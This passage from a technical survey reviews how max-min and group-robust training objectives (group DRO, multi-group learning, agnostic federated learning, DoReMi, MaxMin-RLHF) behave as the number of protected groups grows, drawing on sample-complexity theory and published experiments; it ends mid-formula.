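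Their bound for classes with VC dimension d still had an extra term of dk/ε. In the example with 100 groups, that term is 2 million, nearly five times the rest of the bound. *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2023) posed removing such terms as an open problem. Two solutions appeared at about the same time. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) reached (d + k)/ε² up to logarithmic factors, which matches the known lower bound. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (Peng, 2023) came almost as close with a different method.

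The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues resembles group DRO, but it also uses the group weights to decide where to collect data. It trains on a stored set of examples and adds to that set only when some group's weight reaches at least twice its last recorded high. In every round it also draws fresh examples from each group to estimate the group's current loss. The numbers of stored and fresh examples from a group both grow with the highest weight the group has had so far. The weights always add up to 1, but if every group in turn received all the weight, their highest weights would add up to k, the number of groups, and the reduction in data would disappear. The main step in the proof is to show that this sum grows far more slowly than k.

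### What the savings require

The savings in examples depend on being able to collect more from whichever group needs them. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao note that existing methods that draw all their data in one batch need about k times as many examples for k groups as for one. A developer with a fixed data set is even worse off if most of the data come from a few large groups.

A learner can collect data in rounds instead of one example at a time. In *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) studied how many rounds are necessary. When some model fits all k groups perfectly, the amount of data needed with r rounds grows roughly as k to a power proportional to 1/r. If the power were exactly 1/r, having 10,000 groups would multiply the data needed by 10,000 in one round, by 100 in two and by 10 in four. For groups that no model fits perfectly, they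 give an algorithm that needs about √k rounds, or about ten for 100 groups, to come close to the smallest possible amount of data.

The result also allows the learner to return a random mixture of models. Zhang and colleagues prove that requiring a single model from the original class can raise the number of samples needed to the order of dk/ε², which removes the advantage of learning the groups together. The proof constructs a difficult case and has a constant of 1/240,000, so it shows how the number of samples can grow but doesn't estimate how much data a typical task needs.

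The restriction still matters because choosing models at random can be problematic for decisions that strongly affect people, as Abernethy and colleagues point out. For finite lists of models, Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao give a method that can return a single classifier using the smaller number of samples, but it guarantees only that the worst-group loss is at most twice the lowest attainable worst-group loss plus ε. If the lowest attainable loss is 0.20, the classifier's could be as high as 0.40 + ε.

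### Whether cleaner labels help

Learning takes far fewer examples if some available model makes no mistakes on any group. About (d + k)/ε examples are then enough, so each extra group adds 1/ε examples instead of 1/ε². With only one group, most of this reduction remains even if some labels are wrong, provided that the chance of a wrong label stays well below one half for every input.

Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, asked whether the same is true for many groups. They assumed that one classifier is best for every group and that each label disagrees with it with a probability of at most η. They even allowed the learner to return a different classifier for each group. Learning together then takes about

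d / (ε(1 − 2η)) + k(ε + η) / ε²

examples. The first term is the cost of learning, which stays low despite the noise. The second is the cost of checking the result on every group. For ε = 0.01, this check takes about 100 examples per group with perfect labels, 200 if 1 percent of labels are wrong and 2,600 if 25 percent are wrong. Cleaner labels therefore do make extra groups cheaper, but the cost stays proportional to k, and it falls to about 1/ε per group only when the noise rate is as low as ε itself.

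Learning tolerates noisy labels better than checking does because it compares classifiers on the same examples. Where two classifiers agree, a wrong label counts equally against both, so the noise cancels out. Checking one classifier on a group requires distinguishing an error rate of, say, 25 percent from one of 26 percent, with no comparison to the best classifier because the best classifier is unknown.

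The alternative is to learn each group separately, which takes about d/ε examples per group. For simple models, this requires fewer examples. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, it takes about 1,000 per group instead of 2,600. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that, when a quarter of the labels are wrong, no method can use far fewer examples than the better of these two options. They do this by placing a difficult case in one of the k groups without revealing which one, so the learner needs many examples from every group.

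Matching each group's own lowest error rate requires even more data when that rate is unknown. It adds at least on the order of √d/ε examples per group, or about 3,200 for d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01.

### Multi-group learning

Rothblum and Yona proposed a different goal in 2021, called multi-group learning. The trained predictor f must do nearly as well on every group as the best available model for that group:

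L_g(f) ≤ (min over h of L_g(h)) + margin_g

Here h ranges over the available models, and the margin depends on how much data group g has. The goal limits each group's excess loss, but f does not have to be one of the available models, so it can treat groups differently. If the margins are small, f also meets the max-min goal, because when every group does nearly as well as it would with its own best model, the worst-off group cannot do much worse than it would under any single compromise model.

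*Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (Tosh and Hsu, 2021) gives two methods. The simpler one produces a decision list, a series of rules such as "if the applicant is over 60, use model 7; otherwise, if the applicant is a woman, use model 3; otherwise, use model 1". Training starts with the single model that performs best overall. It then looks for a group on which another model would do clearly better than the current list, puts a rule for that group at the top, and repeats until it finds no such group. Each new rule lowers the overall loss, so the process eventually ends.

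The second method gives smaller margins. Up to a constant, they are about

√(ln(number of models × number of groups) / n_g)

Suppose there are a million models and a group has 1,000 examples. The group's margin is 0.12 if the developer protects four groups and 0.14 if they protect 1,024. The margin grows so little because the number of groups appears only inside the logarithm.

The decision list is easy to read, but its margins are larger and depend more heavily on the size of the smallest group. The second method avoids this, but its training and prediction procedures are more complex. Tosh and Hsu prove that a simple method can match it if every group has some model that predicts it perfectly. A decision list also requires group membership data at prediction time, and using attributes such as race this way may be illegal in lending.

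Multi-group learning also does not guarantee equally reliable results for every group. A max-min learner that can collect data on demand keeps sampling a small group until it has estimated that group's loss to within ε, whereas a multi-group learner with a fixed data set allows the group a wide margin of excess loss. As with any limit on excess loss, a predictor can also meet the requirement while performing badly on a group.

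The logarithm does not compensate for shrinking groups either. With 1,024 separate groups of fewer than ten examples each, the margin in the example above is more than 1, so it guarantees nothing about an error rate, which cannot exceed 1.

Overlapping groups need much less data than separate ones because one example can count towards many of them. Suppose the ten yes-or-no attributes are independent and evenly split, and the developer protects every group defined by one, two or three of them. That makes 1,160 groups, more than the 1,024 from crossing all ten, but even the smallest have about 1,250 of the 10,000 examples, so every group's margin is about 0.13 or less.

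## Experiments that change the number of groups

Few experiments compare models trained with different numbers of groups. The largest goes from 4 groups to 144, and its worst-group scores were mostly lower with 64 groups than with 16. But the number of classes, the amount of data and the strength of a misleading cue also changed. Another experiment changed only how the training data was divided, and going from 4 groups to 8 made no significant difference.

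### From 4 to 144 groups

Mussard and colleagues built Stylized Meta-Album by redrawing photographs in other visual styles. They might give a picture of a bird the colours and textures of a storm cloud or a Fauvist painting. Each of its 12 data sets has 20 classes and 20 styles, and every combination of class and style is a group.

Each experiment uses K classes and K styles, which makes K² groups. It pairs each class with one style and keeps all the training images with that combination, but only a small share of those with any other combination. In one example with three classes, the training set has 428 wood ducks in the style of autumn leaves but only 43 in each of the other two styles. A model can therefore do well in training by recognising the style instead of the bird. This shortcut fails on the test images because they are balanced across styles.

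Mussard and colleagues tested K = 2, 4, 8 and 12, which gave 4, 16, 64 and 144 groups, with the smaller groups at 10 percent of their full size. They also tried 5 and 20 percent with K = 2. On eight of the data sets, they compared average training with group DRO, two ways of balancing the groups, two ways of balancing the classes, and a method that trains a second time with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong. Group subsampling, the simplest way of balancing the groups, discards examples until every group is the same size as the smallest.

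As K increased, average training caught up with the specialised methods on most data sets. At K = 12, no other method that trains without group labels was significantly better than average training on any of the eight data sets. Group subsampling generally did at least as well as group DRO. On the dog and plant-disease images, group DRO had the best worst-group accuracy in some settings, but group subsampling overtook it at K = 8. Mussard and colleagues suggest that group DRO's changing weights can overemphasise small, noisy groups.

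The table gives worst-group accuracy, in percent, for group subsampling on six data sets. Each score is averaged over 50 runs with ten different selections of classes and styles.

| Data set | 4 groups | 16 groups | 64 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes | 52.6 | 69.4 | 21.5 |
| Birds | 84.2 | 93.5 | 84.2 |
| Dogs | 46.5 | 50.1 | 34.9 |
| Plants | 78.6 | 83.2 | 59.5 |
| Aerial photographs | 67.0 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
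| Textures | 54.3 | 33.3 | 4.3 |

Worst-group accuracy rose on four of the six data sets between 4 and 16 groups, then fell on all six between 16 and 64. Mussard and colleagues do not give overall accuracy for each number of groups, writing only that it remained "relatively high" on several data sets where worst-group accuracy came close to zero. This is weak evidence that the drop in worst-group accuracy was much larger than any drop in overall accuracy.

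### What else changed with K

A larger K also makes the task harder because the model has to choose among more classes. Random guessing is right half the time with two classes and one time in 12 with twelve. The training set also grows, and if the classes are equally large, it has about 11 times as many images at K = 12 as at K = 2.

The shortcut also becomes less reliable. Each class has one full-sized group and K − 1 groups of a tenth that size, so the share of its images in the paired style is

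1 / (1 + 0.1 × (K − 1))

A model that looks only at style would get 91 percent of the training images right with K = 2 classes, 77 percent with K = 4, 59 percent with K = 8 and 48 percent with K = 12. To reduce its training loss further, it has to learn to recognise the objects.

Mussard and colleagues conclude that increasing diversity improves fairness, and suggest that more varied examples help the model to generalise. A simpler explanation, supported by the arithmetic, is that they weakened the shortcut by adding styles without shrinking the minority groups. Keeping the shortcut 91 percent reliable at K = 12 would have required reducing each minority group to less than 1 percent of its full size. Group subsampling benefits from the same change because, with equally large classes, it keeps 57 percent of the training images at K = 12, compared with only 18 percent at K = 2.

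The methods may also look alike at high K because their worst-group scores are all low. This is clearest for the texture images, which have about 120 original photographs per class. Half of these are for training and 30 percent for testing, so a minority group has at most about six training images and 36 test images. A model guessing randomly among the eight classes would be right 12.5 percent of the time on average, but its lowest score across 64 groups of 36 test images would usually be 0 or 3 percent. Group subsampling's 4.3 percent is hardly better, so this score gives almost no information about how well the model does for most groups.

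### Choosing a model by its three worst groups

Such low scores also make it harder to choose a good model. Mussard and colleagues used an automated search to choose settings such as the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. The search tests each model on validation images and uses the results to choose which settings to try next. If most settings produce a worst-group accuracy near zero, the results provide little information for that choice.

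They therefore tried selecting models by their average accuracy on the three worst groups. The table shows the final worst-group accuracy, in percent, of group subsampling with 64 groups under three selection rules.

| Data set | Selected by overall accuracy | Selected by worst group | Selected by three worst groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes | 19.8 | 21.5 | 22.7 |
| Birds | 85.3 | 84.2 | 94.2 |
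| Dogs | 31.2 | 34.9 | 34.3 |
| Plants | 64.3 | 59.5 | 66.9 |
| Aerial photographs | 56.9 | 55.5 | 59.1 |
| Textures | 5.4 | 4.3 | 6.6 |

Selecting by the three worst groups gave better results than selecting by the worst group on five of the six data sets, although only the gains on birds and plants were clearly larger than the noise. On four data sets, even selecting by overall accuracy was better for the worst group than selecting by the worst group. With only four groups, selecting by the three worst had no consistent advantage, since it is then almost the same as selecting by overall accuracy.

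The selection rule explains some of the apparent harm from adding groups. On the bird images, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.5 percent with 16 groups to 84.2 percent with 64 when the researchers selected by the worst group. Under the top-3 rule, it rose from 92.1 to 94.2 percent. On plants, the top-3 rule reduced the drop from 24 points to 16. On textures, however, accuracy still fell by more than 30 points. A developer whose model gets worse as groups are added should therefore check the selection rule before deciding to protect fewer groups.

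### The same data, divided differently

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, came closer to isolating the effect of the groups. They changed only the groups used in training and kept the data, task, network and training settings the same. They also scored every model on the same groups, so a longer list of groups in training could not automatically lower the score.

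The experiments use training data with a misleading cue that usually matches the correct label. In one task, the label is whether a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs, the cue is a pacemaker, and a second attribute is the patient's sex. The cue matches the label for 95 percent of one sex and 80 percent of the other. In the test data, the cue is unrelated to the label. The other tasks use handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and online comments.

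The table shows results for several ways of forming the groups, averaged over group DRO and resampling, which draws equally often from every group. The distance (KL divergence) is how far the training data remain from the balanced test data after the best reweighting of the groups, with 0 meaning a perfect match. Accuracy is for whichever of the two groups defined by the second attribute has the lower accuracy.

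| Groups used in training | Number of groups | Distance from balanced data | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average training) | – | 0.527 | 70.5% |
| Second attribute | 2 | 0.527 | 69.4% |
| Second attribute × label | 4 | 0.527 | 69.9% |
| Second attribute × label, each split at random | 8 | 0.527 | 70.0% |
| Random groups | 4 | 0.527 | 69.3% |
| Cue matches label or does not | 2 | 0.113 | 77.2% |
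| Cue × label | 4 | 0.113 | 77.9% |
| Cue × label, each split at random | 8 | 0.113 | 77.8% |
| Cue × label × second attribute | 8 | 0 | 79.2% |

The number of groups made almost no difference. Two groups worked nearly as well as eight if they separated the examples where the cue matches the label from those where it does not. Training can then give more weight to the mismatched examples, which teaches the model to ignore the cue. Grouping by sex does not allow this, because the cue still matches the label in at least 80 percent of the data however the two groups are weighted. Splitting a group at random gives two halves with the same mixture of examples, so it does not change the useful ways to reweight the data.

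Across the methods Alloula and colleagues tested, the choice of groups also mattered for overall AUC on the balanced test data. Some groupings raised it by more than 0.07, and others lowered it by up to 0.08. Grouping by the second attribute alone lowered it in 10 of 16 experiments. This attribute was a natural choice because average training worked better for one of its two groups than for the other, but it did not cause the problem. A max-min objective can therefore lower overall performance even with only two groups, if the groups are poorly chosen.

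Alloula and colleagues also tried a more realistic split of the online comments, replacing broad groups, such as comments that mention gender, with narrower ones, such as comments that mention men. Again they found no significant difference. They conclude that finer groups are unlikely to do harm in practice, but this goes well beyond their evidence, because the experiment had at most eight groups. Splitting four groups into eight halves the average group size, whereas splitting them into 1,024 would divide it by 256.

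A model is not always less accurate for a group with fewer training examples, because it can learn from other groups. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues further trained existing models on a fixed amount of data, varying one group's share from 0 to 100 percent. A chest X-ray model was as accurate for older patients when this further training included none of their images as when it included only theirs. A skin-lesion model was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source when the training included none of them. The researchers found that a group's share mattered more when the original model represented that group very differently from the others. Splitting a group whose members resemble everyone else may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, even if each part has few examples.

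### Equal rates for many subgroups

In most research on very large numbers of groups, the goal is to equalise a rate across groups, such as the false-positive rate (the share of truly negative cases that the model labels positive), rather than to maximise the performance of the worst-off group. Liu and colleagues point out that a low worst-group loss does not imply that a model equalises such rates. The accuracy lost by equalising rates is therefore only indirect evidence about max-min objectives.

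*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) compared group DRO with a penalty aimed at the groups with the most extreme error patterns. On 3,300 eye scans with groups based on age, race and sex, group DRO reduced a measure of unequal error rates from 0.354 to 0.323, while the penalty reduced it to 0.226. Overall AUC fell by 0.011 with group DRO and by 0.006 with the penalty. On a much larger set of chest X-rays, group DRO lowered AUC by 0.008. These losses are small for a model that has to serve groups defined by three attributes, but the researchers did not vary the number of groups.

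Interest in large collections of subgroups goes back to 2018, when Kearns and colleagues described "fairness gerrymandering". In one example, people are blue or green and male or female, and the correct labels are random. A classifier gives a positive label only to blue men and green women. Its false-positive rate is 50 percent for men, women, blue people and green people, so it looks fair on each attribute. But the rate is 100 percent for blue men and green women and zero for everyone else. Because the labels are random, the error rate is still 50 percent in all four combinations, so a max-min objective based on error rates would treat them as equally well served.

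*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) tests a way to prevent this. The method protects every subgroup that a linear rule can pick out from the protected attributes, so there can be a huge number of overlapping groups. In each round, an auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest violation, and a learner then chooses a model that balances accuracy against the violations found so far. The size of a violation is the gap between the subgroup's false-positive rate and the overall rate, multiplied by the share of all cases that are both in the subgroup and truly negative.

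On crime data from American communities, with 18 protected attributes, the method reduced the largest violation from 0.026 to less than 0.005, while the error rate rose from 12 to 16 percent. For a subgroup whose truly negative cases make up a tenth of all the data, that reduction would shrink a gap of 26 percentage points to less than 5. On a data set of 396 students, eliminating the measured violations raised the error rate by only 2 percentage points.

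Kearns and colleagues also compared their method with one that protects only groups defined by a single attribute. On three of the four data sets, the simpler method left much larger violations among the subgroups. On the fourth, about law students, protecting single attributes was nearly enough. This comparison changes the list of protected groups while keeping the data and the type of model the same, as a test of the survey's claim should. However, they measured both error and fairness on the training data. Their results show that a model can satisfy many constraints with a moderate loss of accuracy, but not that small subgroups remain protected when the model is applied to new people.

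*Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) compared several popular training methods using a measure that combines each group's performance with the differences between groups. None improved on a simple baseline. The methods had appeared to make models fairer under earlier measures because they made results worse for the best-served group instead of better for the worst-served. A max-min objective does not reward this levelling down.

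Researchers have since focused on the shortage of data in small groups. For this reason, *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) rejects the simple approach of treating every combination of attributes as a new protected attribute. A test in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) has only 993 training examples for 35 subgroups defined by race, sex and age, an average of about 28 each.

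*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how the number of subgroups affects computing time, using artificial data with randomly assigned attributes. Training took 27 percent longer with 16,384 subgroups, the largest number tested, than with 16. The data set had 65,536 examples, so 16,384 subgroups had an average of four each. The test did not measure how accuracy changed with the number of subgroups.

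Kim and colleagues' experiments on real data show why the number of groups can be misleading. Their version of the data on American communities has 18 yes-or-no attributes, which allow 262,144 combinations. Only 1,180 of these occur among the 1,994 communities, and all but five contain at most 1 percent of the data. Their method equalises the model's predictions across subgroups above a minimum size and across larger groups defined by one or two attributes, rather than trying to protect each tiny subgroup separately. Lowering the minimum size did not guarantee fair results for the smallest subgroups.

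### The missing experiment

None of these experiments shows that increasing the number of groups by itself causes a large drop in overall accuracy under a max-min objective. The strongest evidence against this effect comes from Alloula and colleagues, but they tested no more than eight groups. Mussard and colleagues tested up to 144 groups but also changed the task and the data. Both used balanced test sets, which count rare combinations as heavily as common ones, so a method could do well on them and still lower accuracy in the original population.

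A direct test would keep the task, training examples and type of model the same, and vary the number of groups the examples are divided into, from two to thousands. Researchers would put equal effort into tuning each model and score all the models on the same people. They would report overall accuracy, along with the lowest accuracy among a fixed list of groups, each large enough to measure reliably.

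The test would need to divide people into more and more groups in two ways, by real attributes and at random. With enough data, the same model would be best for every random group, so any harm from adding random groups would have to come from limited data or the training method. If dividing people by real attributes lowered performance more than dividing them at random into groups of the same sizes, conflicts between groups would be a likely cause. Repeating the test with more data would show which performance losses shrink as the groups become larger.

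Stylized Meta-Album already has suitable images. Researchers could train group DRO on all 20 classes and 20 styles every time and change only the groups. They could start with the 20 classes as groups, then divide each class into broad families of styles, and finally use all 400 combinations of class and style. The images and the strength of the shortcut would stay the same.

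## Training with tens to thousands of naturally occurring groups

Real data often come in ready-made groups, such as medical images from different hospitals, reviews by different customers or text from different sources. On such groups, group DRO usually did no better than training to minimise average loss, and with hundreds or thousands of groups it lowered average accuracy by a few points. The number of groups may not be the reason, since results differed little between 2 groups and 512 in a test on a single data set. In language modelling, a max-min method even produced a mixture of text sources that improved results on every source.

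### Hospitals, cameras and code repositories

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) compared average training with group DRO on ten data sets, seven of which are in the table. The first column of scores is for new examples from groups in the training data, and the second is for groups not in the training data, such as another hospital. Each cell gives the score for average training, then for group DRO. Scores are percent accuracy, except for the molecules, which are scored by average precision, a measure of how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

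| Task | Groups in training | Same groups | New groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue | 3 hospitals | 93.2 / 93.7 | 70.3 / 68.4 |
| Finding wheat heads in photographs | 18 photo sessions | 77.1 / 76.2 | 51.2 / 47.9 |
| Identifying genetic treatments of cells | laboratory batches (51 in all) | – | 29.9 / 23.0 |
| Identifying animals | 243 cameras | 75.7 / 71.6 | 71.6 / 72.7 |
| Predicting star ratings from reviews | 1,252 reviewers | 74.7 / 72.5 | 71.9 / 70.0 |
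| Completing computer code | 5,477 repositories | 74.5 / 71.0 | 69.6 / 67.9 |
| Predicting properties of molecules | molecular scaffolds (120,084 in all) | – | 27.2 / 22.4 |

New groups are a harsh test of a max-min objective, because a model that does well for the worst hospital in its training data may still do poorly for a hospital it has never seen. Results for groups that also appeared in training are more informative. On these, group DRO did not lower accuracy with three hospitals, but lowered it by 0.9 points with 18 photo sessions and by 2.2 to 4.1 points with hundreds or thousands of groups. This is roughly what we would expect if protecting many groups lowered performance.

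The worst-served groups did not gain in return, at least among the reviewers. Koh and colleagues measured accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, meaning the model did worse for only a tenth of reviewers. For reviewers in the training data, this accuracy fell from 57.3 percent under average training to 55.8 percent under group DRO. Accuracy under average training varied more between reviewers than chance would explain. With 75 test reviews each, chance alone would have put the 10th percentile for new reviewers at 65.4 percent, but it was 53.8 percent.

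### Why the data sets are not comparable

Besides the number of groups, the seven tasks differ in the kind of model they use, the size of their groups and how much those groups have in common. The average scaffold has fewer than four molecules, whereas each hospital in the training data has about 100,000 image patches. Koh and colleagues chose most training settings for average training and reused them for group DRO. They kept the step size for the group weights at 0.01 regardless of the number of groups.

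Their version of group DRO also samples every group equally often. The number of photographs per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494, so a camera with a handful of photographs can supply as many training examples as one with thousands. Training then repeats those few photographs many times.

Results on the code repositories suggest that this sampling, and not the focus on the worst group, caused much of the drop in performance. Training made three passes through about 14 million tokens (words and symbols of code) in blocks of 256, so it drew only about 30 blocks from each of the 5,477 repositories. With a step size of 0.01, a repository whose loss was higher than another's by 1 at every draw would end up with e^0.3, or 1.35, times the other's weight, so the weights stayed fairly close to equal. CORAL, a method that gives all groups equal weight and penalises differences in how the network represents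 them, had almost the same accuracy as group DRO, with 70.8 percent on the training repositories and 67.9 percent on new ones.

### From 2 to 512 groups of comments

Koh and colleagues also varied the number of groups on a data set of 269,038 online comments, which models had to classify as toxic or harmless. They scored every model on the same 16 groups, each containing the comments that shared a correct label and mentioned one of eight identities, such as "female" or "Muslim".

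| Training method | Number of groups | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | – | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Equal sampling of toxic and harmless comments | 2 | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO, label | 2 | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| Group DRO, label × mention of Black identity | 4 | 89.9% | 70.0% |

They then trained a model with 512 groups, one for every combination of the label and the eight identities, and write, without giving numbers, that it performed similarly to the other group DRO models. Alloula and colleagues saw no significant difference between four groups and eight, and this result extends their finding to many more groups. Max-min training with only two groups already lowered average accuracy by about two points.

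The test provides less evidence about small groups. Comments that mention several identities are rare, so many of the 512 combinations must contain few comments or none, but the 16 test groups are all fairly large. Almost all of the improvement came from giving toxic comments more weight, which simple resampling did just as well.

### More groups in the data

Adding groups to the training data can help a lot, even when protecting each group separately does not. When Koh and colleagues replaced some of their European wheat photographs with the same number from the test regions, accuracy on those regions rose from 49.6 to 63.3 percent under average training. In the tumour task, adding one slide from the new hospital raised accuracy on that hospital's other slides from 71.0 to 82.9 percent. No change of objective in these experiments produced gains nearly as large on new groups.

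However, more data from a group does not always help. Koh and colleagues studied records of New York police stops on suspicion of carrying a weapon, and trained a model to predict whether the person had one. They set the model's threshold to find 60 percent of all weapons. Only 13.5 percent of the Black pedestrians it flagged had a weapon, compared with 36.2 percent of the white pedestrians it flagged. When they trained on the same number of stops, but only of Black pedestrians, the figure for Black pedestrians was 13.1 percent. They concluded that the records were noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing, and that group DRO was unlikely to help. A max-min objective would still concentrate training on such a group, even if this lowered performance on the others.

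### Phones and other devices as groups

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. A phone keyboard might learn to predict the next word this way. Each device has its own data, so a developer can treat each device as a group and may then have millions of groups to protect.

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, proposed training for the worst possible mixture of the groups' data. The worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so this is a max-min objective. They tested it with two or three groups at a time:

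- On the Adult income data, only 413 of the 32,561 training examples were people with doctorates. Test accuracy for people with doctorates rose from 69.6 to 71.5 percent, while overall accuracy fell from 82.1 to 80.1.
- On pictures of three kinds of clothing, accuracy for shirts, the hardest kind, rose from 71.2 to 74.5 percent, and overall accuracy rose from 81.8 to 82.3.
- In a language model trained on documents and film dialogue, perplexity on documents fell from 97.0 to 86.3 but rose from 62.5 to 78.5 on dialogue. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so lower is better. The loss on dialogue rose by about twice as much as the loss on documents fell.

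Even with only a few groups, overall performance could rise or fall. When there are many devices, Mohri and colleagues advise against treating each one as a group, because a model trained that way may do poorly on new data. They recommend grouping similar devices instead, for example by the user's native language or the app they are typing in. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) takes the same approach because the error bound depends on the device with the least data, and a typical device has only a few hundred examples.

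Many groups can also make training slower. Mohri and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simple algorithm that updates the group weights using one example from one random group at each step. For convex losses, the part of the error that comes from the group weights is at most proportional to

p / √T

for p groups and T steps. Going from 10 groups to 1,000 would therefore take up to 10,000 times as many steps for the same guarantee. In the training game of Diana and colleagues, the same increase only tripled the number of rounds, but there the regulator measures every group's loss in every round. The bound is an upper limit, and real training may need far fewer steps.

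### A softer objective

A developer can also give high-loss devices extra weight without attending only to the worst one. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, minimise

sum over k of p_k × F_k^(q + 1) / (q + 1)

where F_k is the average loss on device k, p_k is the device's weight, such as its share of the data, and q sets how much the objective favours badly served devices. In each training step, device k's influence is proportional to p_k × F_k^q. Suppose two devices have equal shares and losses of 0.2 and 0.8. With q = 0 they count equally, which is average training. With q = 1 the second counts 4 times as much as the first, and with q = 5 it counts 1,024 times as much. As q grows, the objective approaches max-min.

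The table compares average training with the softer objective, using the value of q that the researchers chose for each data set. Each cell gives both accuracies in percent, with average training first.

| Data set | q | Average | Worst 10% of devices | Best 10% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 1 | 80.8 / 79.0 | 18.8 / 31.1 | 100 / 100 |
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.3 / 87.7 | 43.0 / 69.9 | 95.7 / 94.0 |
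| Sentiment of tweets | 1 | 65.1 / 66.5 | 15.9 / 23.0 | 100 / 100 |
| Shakespeare's plays | 0.001 | 51.1 / 52.1 | 39.7 / 42.1 | 72.9 / 69.0 |

On the vehicle data, the worst tenth of devices gained 27 points, while the other devices lost almost nothing. The Shakespeare result is weaker evidence. With q = 0.001, a device with twice another's loss gets only 0.07 percent more weight, so the reweighting is very unlikely to have caused the improvement. The improvement more likely came from chance or from the method's changes to the size of the training steps.

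Li and colleagues also compared their softer objective with Mohri's max-min objective on the Adult and clothing data. For people with doctorates, accuracy was 69.9 percent with average training, 73.0 with the max-min objective and 74.4 with the softer one. For shirts, it was 66.0, 71.4 and 74.7 percent. Both objectives lowered overall accuracy by between 0.7 and 1.7 points compared with average training. The softer objective's advantage is uncertain because the max-min scores varied by 2 to 4 points between runs, but its accuracy for the worst group was at least as high as that of the max-min objective, which is designed to maximise it. The researchers suspect that the max-min objective is harder to optimise because it changes abruptly when a different group becomes the worst.

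They also tried sampling every device equally often. This tended to make accuracy more even on the training data but less even on new data, probably because the model overfitted devices with very few examples. Koh and colleagues sampled cameras and repositories equally in their experiments, which carries the same risk.

### Choosing a mixture of text sources

Language models learn from text that developers gather from many sources, and the developers have to decide how much of each to use. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to choose the proportions for the Pile, a collection with 22 sources, including web pages, Wikipedia, court opinions and computer code. Their method has three steps:

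1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO on its excess loss, here measured relative to the reference model. Record the average weight of each source over the whole of training.
3. Use these averages as the new proportions, and train a large model on the new mixture in the ordinary way.

In an experiment with small models of 280 million parameters and a large model of 8 billion, the new mixture lowered the large model's loss on all 22 sources. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points. With the new mixture, it took 75,000 training steps to match the accuracy it reached after 200,000 steps with the default mixture.

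The large model improved even on sources it saw much less often. The share of general web pages rose from 11 to 61 percent, while the share of scientific preprints fell from 10.5 to 0.4 percent. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model needs few examples to learn the most predictable text, and that the least predictable text is close to what an untrained model already predicts. On this explanation, training can use less of both and more text of medium difficulty, which teaches the model things that help on all sources.

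This is a counterexample to the idea that attending to the worst-served group must lower average performance. It is consistent with the proof that average training minimises the average loss, because that proof compares the best available models. Training of a large language model ends well before it reaches the best available model, and a different training mixture can get closer in the same number of steps.

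Training directly on the max-min objective was much less successful. The next table gives the worst-source loss and the average loss across sources for models of three sizes.

| Model | Worst source | Average | Sources with lower loss than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million, default mixture (baseline) | 2.39 | 2.32 | – |
| 280 million, group DRO (the proxy) | 2.33 | 2.27 | 19 |
| 280 million, new mixture | 2.19 | 2.13 | 22 |
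| 1 billion, default mixture (baseline) | 1.94 | 1.87 | – |
| 1 billion, group DRO (the proxy) | 2.11 | 2.02 | 0 |
| 1 billion, new mixture | 1.92 | 1.83 | 19 |
| 8 billion, default mixture (baseline) | 1.71 | 1.64 | – |
| 8 billion, new mixture from the 280-million proxy | 1.46 | 1.40 | 22 |

At 1 billion parameters, group DRO made the model worse on every source. Another model of the same size, trained on the mixture that group DRO had found, did better both on average and on the worst source. A conflict between sources therefore cannot explain the result, and the group DRO training procedure must have failed to find a good solution that was available. Xie and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how the weights are used. They multiply each source's loss when training the group DRO model (the proxy), but determine how much text is drawn from each source when training the final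 model.

Excess loss also mattered. Using the proxy's ordinary loss instead, which favours the hardest sources, produced a mixture that gave lower accuracy.

Having more groups may even have helped. On another collection, with only 8 sources, the method's first mixture was no better than equal proportions. A second round, starting from that mixture, performed as well as proportions that other researchers had tuned using the test tasks. Xie and colleagues suggest that the effect may have been smaller because there were fewer sources, which gave the method less to adjust. But they warn that with very fine divisions, group DRO could put all the weight on a few worst-case examples. The two collections also differed in their text and starting proportions, so comparing them doesn't show how many sources would be best.

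### People with different preferences

Developers also train language models on people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers with high predicted rewards. A single reward model blends everyone's preferences, so a minority's may have little influence.

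Chakraborty and colleagues' *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) uses a separate reward model for each group and selects the language model π that maximises

min over u of R_u(π) − β × D(π, π_ref)

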